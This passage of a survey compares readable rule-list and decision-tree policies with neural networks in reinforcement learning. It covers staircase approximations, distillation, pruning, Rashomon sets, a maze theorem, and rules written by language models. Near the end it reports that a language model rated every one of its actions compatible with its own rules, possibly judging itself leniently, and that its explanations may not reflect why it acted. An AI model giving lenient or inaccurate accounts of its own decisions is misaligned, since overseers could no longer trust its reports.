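| Qian and colleagues | Ms. Pac-Man | tree on network features | about 100% of the network's | 100% |
| | RoadRunner | tree on network features | 99% to 103% of the network's | 100% |
| | Lunar lander | tree | 46% to 82% of the network's | 100% |
| Qian and Zhao | Ms. Pac-Man | tree on network features | slightly above PPO, slightly below DQN and A2C | no figure |

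## Why is score lost, and when is nothing lost?

A short rule list loses score when its tests cannot match the boundary where the right action changes, when it lacks information that a network has, or when training produces the wrong list. It loses nothing when a task has a good policy that is simple and someone finds it. A theorem guarantees a good policy with quick decisions for some mazes, and experiments have found simple ones for other small tasks. For games with many objects on the screen, there is no such theorem, and researchers have had little success finding simple policies that play well so far.

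### A diagonal boundary

Suppose a Pong agent reads the height of its paddle and the height of the ball, each between 0 and 1. It should move up when the ball is higher than the paddle and down otherwise. If we draw a square with the paddle's height along the bottom and the ball's height up the side, the right action changes along the diagonal. A threshold test can only cut the square vertically or horizontally, so a rule list has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase:

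1. If the paddle is at most 0.2 and the ball is above 0.1, move up.
2. If the paddle is at most 0.4 and the ball is above 0.3, move up.
3. If the paddle is at most 0.6 and the ball is above 0.5, move up.
4. If the paddle is at most 0.8 and the ball is above 0.7, move up.
5. If the ball is above 0.9, move up.
6. Otherwise, move down.

These five rules and the default divide the square into five strips. In each strip the list is wrong in two small triangles with sides of 0.1, one on either side of the step. With n evenly spaced rules there are 2n triangles with sides of 1/(2n), so the total area where the list is wrong is

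2n × ½ × (1/(2n))² = 1/(4n)

The mistakes cover 5% of the square with 5 rules and 1% with 25. Spacing the steps better hardly helps, since n rules of this form can't get below 1/(4n + 2), or 4.5% with 5 rules. The single test "ball minus paddle is above 0" makes no mistakes.

The problem gets worse with more readings. If the boundary is a slanted plane through three readings, halving the error takes roughly four times as many rules instead of twice as many.

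A 5% error can lower the score by less than 5%. In the paddle example, all the mistakes happen when the ball is within 0.1 of the paddle's height, and a paddle that reaches 0.1 in each direction would hit the ball anyway. Similar mistakes are more likely to lower the score in balancing tasks, because a well-balanced pole spends nearly all its time close to the line where the correct push changes.

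### Slanted tests and formulas

One remedy is to allow tests on weighted sums of readings, which cut the space at a slant. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, use such tests to imitate networks whose actions are continuous, such as how hard to turn a joint. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the network, group the states it visits into clusters, and sample new states near the cluster centres.
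2. Fit a tree with slanted tests to the network's actions in those states. Each endpoint holds a linear formula for each action instead of a fixed value.
3. Merge neighbouring regions if one formula fits both, and write each remaining region as a rule.
4. Let the rules play, add the states where their actions differ a lot from the network's, and train again.

The table compares ORCAID with ordinary decision trees and with Cubist, an older method that has ordinary threshold tests but also ends in formulas. Scores are percentages of the network's score, averaged over nine runs. Size is a rough count of the numbers and conditions in the model.

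| Task | ORCAID score | ORCAID size | Tree score | Tree size | Cubist score | Cubist size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 98% | 24 | 99% | 185 | 97% | 49 |
| Pendulum | 92% | 59 | 93% | 1,625 | 95% | 250 |
| Lunar lander | 90% | 316 | 39% | 4,099 | 88% | 1,161 |
| Inverted pendulum | 84% | 19 | 85% | 848 | 82% | 27 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103% | 146 | 5% | 4,147 | 69% | 1,595 |
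| Reacher | 80% | 457 | 56% | 3,328 | 81% | 4,820 |
| Swimmer | 90% | 62 | 95% | 2,384 | 101% | 2,761 |
| Hopper | 89% | 720 | 17% | 4,238 | 86% | 850 |
| Half-cheetah | 78% | 3,215 | 47% | 6,032 | 85% | 7,500 |

The ordinary trees do very badly on some tasks. Each endpoint holds one fixed action, so the tree has to approximate the actions in steps, as well as the boundaries. In the inverted double pendulum, where one pole stands on top of another, small errors in the force add up until the poles fall.

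Cubist uses no slanted tests but scores about as well as ORCAID on most tasks. This suggests that the higher scores come mostly from the formulas, and that slanted tests mainly make the model smaller. The sizes exaggerate how big the trees are, because each test is counted once for every path it is on. In mountain car, a tree with seven tests and eight endpoints counts as 40.

This makes the rules harder to read. One rule for the swimmer, a simulated three-part body that moves through a fluid, multiplies two joint angles and three speeds by different weights and checks whether the total is above 0.4. If so, two longer formulas set the torques. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the largest positive and largest negative weights to interpret the condition as meaning that the swimmer is folded up and pushing off. That interpretation is helpful, but it ignores three of the five inputs.

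Six language models, not people, rated these rules on a scale from 1 to 5. In mountain car, ORCAID got 4.3 and the tree got 2.1. In hopper and half-cheetah, the two hardest tasks, the trees got slightly higher ratings than ORCAID despite their poor task scores.

Adding the right input can achieve the same thing with more readable rules. If the agent receives "ball height minus paddle height" as an input, one ordinary threshold is enough. But someone has to know in advance which combination matters.

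### Missing information

A policy can't react to a difference it doesn't observe. Suppose a robot reads only the distance to the object in front of it. At every distance, half of the objects are curtains, where driving on earns 10 points, and half are walls, where turning away earns 10 points. The wrong action earns nothing. Any policy based on distance alone averages 5 points, however many rules it has, while a policy that could tell curtains from walls would average 10.

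A network with the same reading would also average 5, so the loss comes from the reading rather than from the rules themselves. In practice, rule lists still lose score to networks because people usually give networks more information. A network can take in the whole screen, while a rule list gets a short set of prepared readings that may leave something out. The first Ms. Pac-Man agent, for example, had no measure of how scattered the ghosts were.

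Rule lists can also lack memory. *DiPRL* (2026) presents a method for learning programs made only of if-else tests, and warns that it may produce a readable but inferior program when a long task needs loops or a way to refer to earlier events. People can extend the language, but this makes the programs harder to follow. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns readable programs for scheduling work, includes a theorem that programs with more levels are stronger. Its experiments still allow only four levels because people struggle to understand large programs.

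### A teacher that a small policy can't copy

Many readable policies are trained to imitate a teacher network. This can fail even when the teacher is perfect and a perfect small policy exists. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) shows this with a grid of four squares. The agent has to reach the bottom right square, where it stays and collects a reward at every step, whatever action it takes.

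A tree with one test can play perfectly by going right in the left column and down otherwise. But the teacher must also choose an action in the goal square, where all four are equally good. If it happens to go left, it uses three actions: right in the left column, down in the top right square and left at the goal. The tree has only two endpoints, so it can't copy all three. If the tree keeps "right" and "left", an agent that starts in the top row moves back and forth between the two top squares forever.

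The researchers trained 100 teachers with Q-learning. When a teacher chose at random among equally good actions, the imitation method VIPER almost always found the perfect one-test tree. When the teacher always took the first of those actions in a fixed order, VIPER usually failed. The loss came from how the teacher broke ties, which had no effect on the teacher's own score.

### Training on reward directly

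The alternative is to train the small policy directly on the reward, without a teacher. Kohler, Akrour and Preux tested one method for this, introduced by Topin and colleagues in 2021, and found that it mostly fails.

In this method, the agent starts each decision knowing only the range of each reading. It can ask a question, such as "is x at most 1?", or take an action in the task. The questions it asks before acting become the tests of a decision tree, and a small reward or penalty for each question controls the tree's size. For the result to be a tree, the agent's choice must depend only on the answers so far, not on the actual readings.

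That restriction makes learning hard. Before the first question, all four squares of the grid look the same to the agent. If it changes what it does after one set of answers, it also changes which situations it meets later, and therefore the value of every other choice. Finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard even with exact knowledge of how the environment works.

On the four-square grid, the learning algorithms mostly returned trees with no tests, which repeat one action forever. When the researchers then tried many training settings, Q-learning found the best tree in 3% of runs and the best ordinary policy for the same grid in 50%. Q-learning did well only on tasks where the agent's actions don't affect what it sees next, which makes them classification problems.

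Kohler, Akrour and Preux also tested cart-pole, where the maximum score is 200, using trees at most two tests deep. The best directly trained trees scored 160 or 175, depending on the algorithm, and the most common ones scored 9.5 or 12. Among trees trained to imitate a network, a typical one scored 185 and the best scored 200. They recommend that researchers either imitate a network or fix the shape of the tree in advance.

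SYMPOL takes the second route. It uses policy gradient to train a tree with sharp, single-reading tests (*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, 2024), so it avoids the conversion in which Silva and colleagues' lists lost so much score. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), SYMPOL was consistently among the best readable methods and earned significantly higher rewards than other tree methods on several tasks, especially lunar lander. But Kohler, Akrour and Preux point out that it often needs extra tricks to keep training stable, and that a tree shape chosen in advance may be too small to play well or so large that it needs pruning.

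Their negative result also doesn't apply to every kind of direct training. The cross-entropy method that found the Ms. Pac-Man lists evaluates complete lists by their scores, and so does BASIL, which found a perfect one-rule policy for a harder version of cart-pole. Neither method has to learn from partial information, but both need many games, and each training run for Ms. Pac-Man took 150,000.

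### Pruning by score

Another approach is to train a tree that is too large and cut it down while watching the score. Ringer and Tokic distil networks into trees with up to 1,024 endpoints, then repeat the following steps:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and compare its reward with a limit on how far it may fall.
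4. Keep the cut if the reward is high enough. Otherwise, split the batch in half and test each half separately.

The table shows some of the steps for a version of lunar lander with continuous engine power, where the network scored 262.

| Endpoints | Average reward | Spread between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | ± 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | ± 164.4 |
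| 33 | 194.1 | ± 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | ± 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | ± 157.2 |

A tree with 32 endpoints scored 206.4, or 87% of the large tree's reward. That score is probably a little too high, because the best of many noisy results tends to be a lucky one. The trees one step before and after it scored 194.1 and 168.2.

Pruning can't recover score that the unpruned tree has already lost. In half-cheetah, the network scored 8,898 and the unpruned tree 5,023. In Walker2d, a simulated pair of legs, the scores were 3,917 and 1,815. In the ordinary version of lunar lander, the tree outscored its teacher, 233 to 149, but the teacher was well short of solving the task.

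The method shortens the trees, so they stay readable, but it may make them less safe. It removes rarely used branches first, and a branch for emergencies is rarely used. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that some of these nodes are crucial, and the reward check is meant to protect them. But if the emergency doesn't come up during the test episodes, removing the branch doesn't lower the reward and the check passes. An auditor should therefore review the removed branches as well as the final tree, which is possible because the method records every cut.

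### Forty thousand small policies

The largest comparison of small policies suggests that the best format depends on the task. Kohler and colleagues took trained networks for 16 tasks from a public collection and distilled them into about 40,000 smaller policies. These came from 15 classes:

- linear policies, which compute one weighted sum per action
- decision trees in five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes
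- trees with slanted tests in the same five sizes
- networks in four sizes, from two layers of 2 units to two layers of 16.

Rule lists were not among these classes. The closest class is the ordinary decision tree, but a rule list is a very lopsided tree, so results for trees don't carry over exactly.

The researchers measured each policy's decision time and code size as proxies for simulatability. They then picked the best policy of each class for each task and ran it for another 100 episodes.

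The small policies almost always matched their teachers in the simple control tasks, but on average they scored below them in the simulated robot tasks and the Atari games. Small networks tended to score highest in the simple control tasks, and trees tended to score highest in the Atari games.

For lunar lander, a network gave the best balance between score and simplicity by either measure, and for Pong a tree did. In lunar lander, simpler policies scored as well as more complicated ones up to a point. In Pong, only policies above a certain level of simplicity solved the game, perhaps because a small policy can't fit the accidental details of its training data.

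No policy solved Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots sharks and rescues divers, and whose object positions take up 180 numbers. The small networks failed too, so the failure is not specific to readable formats. All the policies that failed were small, so the study doesn't show whether a tree with thousands of nodes could play the game.

The researchers also trained a model to predict how simple a task's policies would be. The number of readings accounted for 81% of the total importance in predicting how long a decision takes, but only 36% in predicting code size. The first figure is high partly because linear policies and networks multiply every reading at every step, so more readings automatically mean more time.

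### Many good models

The most general argument that readability need not lower a model's score comes from Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which concerns models that make predictions from data. Limited data usually can't single out one best model, so many different models fit almost equally well. If this group is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple one.

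Researchers call this group the *Rashomon set*. For a class of models whose best member is f*, it contains every model f with

Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f*) + ε

where ε is how much extra error one is willing to accept. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model under weak assumptions. The paper also gives a rule of thumb for telling whether the set is large, which is to run many different kinds of algorithm and see if they perform about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) goes further and concludes that there is often no excuse for using black boxes, because programs can now search the set for a model that people can read.

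The argument applies only partly to policies. An agent that trains in a simulator can play as many games as its computing budget allows, so a shortage of data is a weaker reason to expect many near-equal policies. A small disagreement between two policies can also grow, because each action affects what the agent sees next. In the double pendulum, a tree that roughly imitated the forces the network applied earned 5% of the network's reward.

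On the other hand, policies can vary in a way that prediction models can't, because in many situations, such as in the goal square of the grid, it doesn't matter what the agent does. Each such situation multiplies the number of equally good policies, and some of these may be much simpler than the one the teacher happened to learn.

The rule of thumb gives mixed results for control tasks. On cart-pole and mountain car, almost every method does about equally well, and very short lists play perfectly or nearly so. On half-cheetah, scores range from about half of the network's score to 85% of it, depending on the format. By Rudin's test, there is less reason to expect a simple policy where the score gap is large. One may still exist, because the methods may have searched badly.

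### The maze theorem

For one family of tasks there is a proof. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, consider mazes with k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions, where the sides of the boxes run parallel to the axes. The agent knows its own coordinates and moves one step at a time along an axis. The moves always work, or fail with the same fixed probability everywhere. The theorem is that some decision tree gives the shortest route from every starting point and has a depth of at most about

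log k + 2ᵈ

up to a constant factor. Each test in the tree may compare a weighted sum of the coordinates with a number.

In two dimensions, the construction works like this:

1. Extend the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, each either completely blocked or completely free.
2. Use a standard shortest-path algorithm to calculate the distance to the goal from every corner where two lines cross.
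3. To choose a move, find the agent's column and then its row by repeatedly halving the possibilities. This takes a number of tests proportional to log k.
4. For each corner of the agent's rectangle, add the distance to that corner and the corner's distance to the goal. Head for the corner with the smallest total.

The proof shows that one of the shortest routes always passes through such a corner. The formula includes 2ᵈ because a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners to compare.

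A shallow tree makes single decisions easy to trace, but it can still be large. With 100 obstacles there are up to 201 lines in each direction, which produce up to 202 × 202 = 40,804 rectangles. Working out one move takes about 20 tests, but the tree needs separate endpoints for tens of thousands of rectangles. Nobody could read through the whole tree, and a rule list with one rule per path would be even longer. Kohler and colleagues raise a related objection, asking how anyone can be sure that such trees are interpretable.

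The theorem also has little bearing on harder tasks. The 2ᵈ term is small in two or three dimensions, but with 20 readings, as in the version of Pong above, it is over a million. The agent gets exact coordinates, so the proof doesn't cover recognising objects in an image. The planning is finished before the agent moves, because the tree stores the distance to the goal from every corner. That works if the obstacles stand still and the map is complete, but the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man move, and chess has far too many positions to store.

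Mansour and colleagues name Go, chess and Atari games as areas where nobody has found an interpretable policy that plays well, and say it is unknown how much score interpretability would lose there. This was slightly too pessimistic for Atari, since VIPER's tree had already played Pong perfectly from prepared readings, though Pong is one of the simplest Atari games.

### Rules written by language models

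Language models can also find good rules, because they have knowledge about the task that a random search lacks. What an auditor can learn from these rules depends on whether they determine the action or only advise a model that then acts.

*Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses rules as advice. At each step, a language model reads a description of the situation and writes five candidate rules. A small trained network picks one. The language model then reads the chosen rule, decides what to do and writes an explanation for people.

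One of their tasks is to decide when to issue a limited number of heat warnings over a season. A rule might be to issue a warning if at least three are left and the heat index is above 105 °F. If the index is 107 and four warnings remain, the rule applies, but the language model makes the final decision and doesn't have to follow it. So a proof that the rule never wastes a warning on a mild day doesn't show that the agent never will. The model also writes new rules at every step, so there is no fixed list to audit.

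Tec and colleagues encourage rules that match the actions. During training, the language model checks whether each rule is detailed enough to predict the best action, and the network earns extra reward if it is. Without this reward, the rules became noticeably less predictive. The model also checked whether each action was compatible with its rule and answered yes every time. This could mean that the agent always followed its rules, or that the model judges its own decisions leniently.

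After 2,000 training steps, the method beat PPO on all three tasks. With 50 times as many steps, PPO still did worse on heat warnings but did better on the two tasks that involve giving a limited number of monitoring devices to patients. In a survey of 40 people, more preferred the method's explanations than preferred those of a language model without the rule selection. But people may prefer an explanation that doesn't accurately describe why the model acted.

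In newer work, the language model only writes the policy. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of each simulator. The agent worked out how actions affect later states and rewards, wrote a program to control the player or robot, and in most cases revised it after seeing how it performed. The finished program chooses every action without a language model.

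These programs matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods on tasks that included StarCraft battles, grid worlds and physical control, with far less practice. On some tasks the first version was good enough without any trial runs. This suggests that part of the score gap in earlier studies came from weak search, because explicit rules that play well existed and a capable programmer could find them. The comparison isn't quite equal, since the coding agent could read exactly how the environment works, while the networks had to learn it by trial and error.

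An auditor can trace such a program, run it on any input and try to prove things about it, because its code fully determines the action. The program may still be hard to read, because the coding agent isn't limited to a short list of rules. It can use loops, calculations or, when it works from recorded data, fitted trees and regressions.
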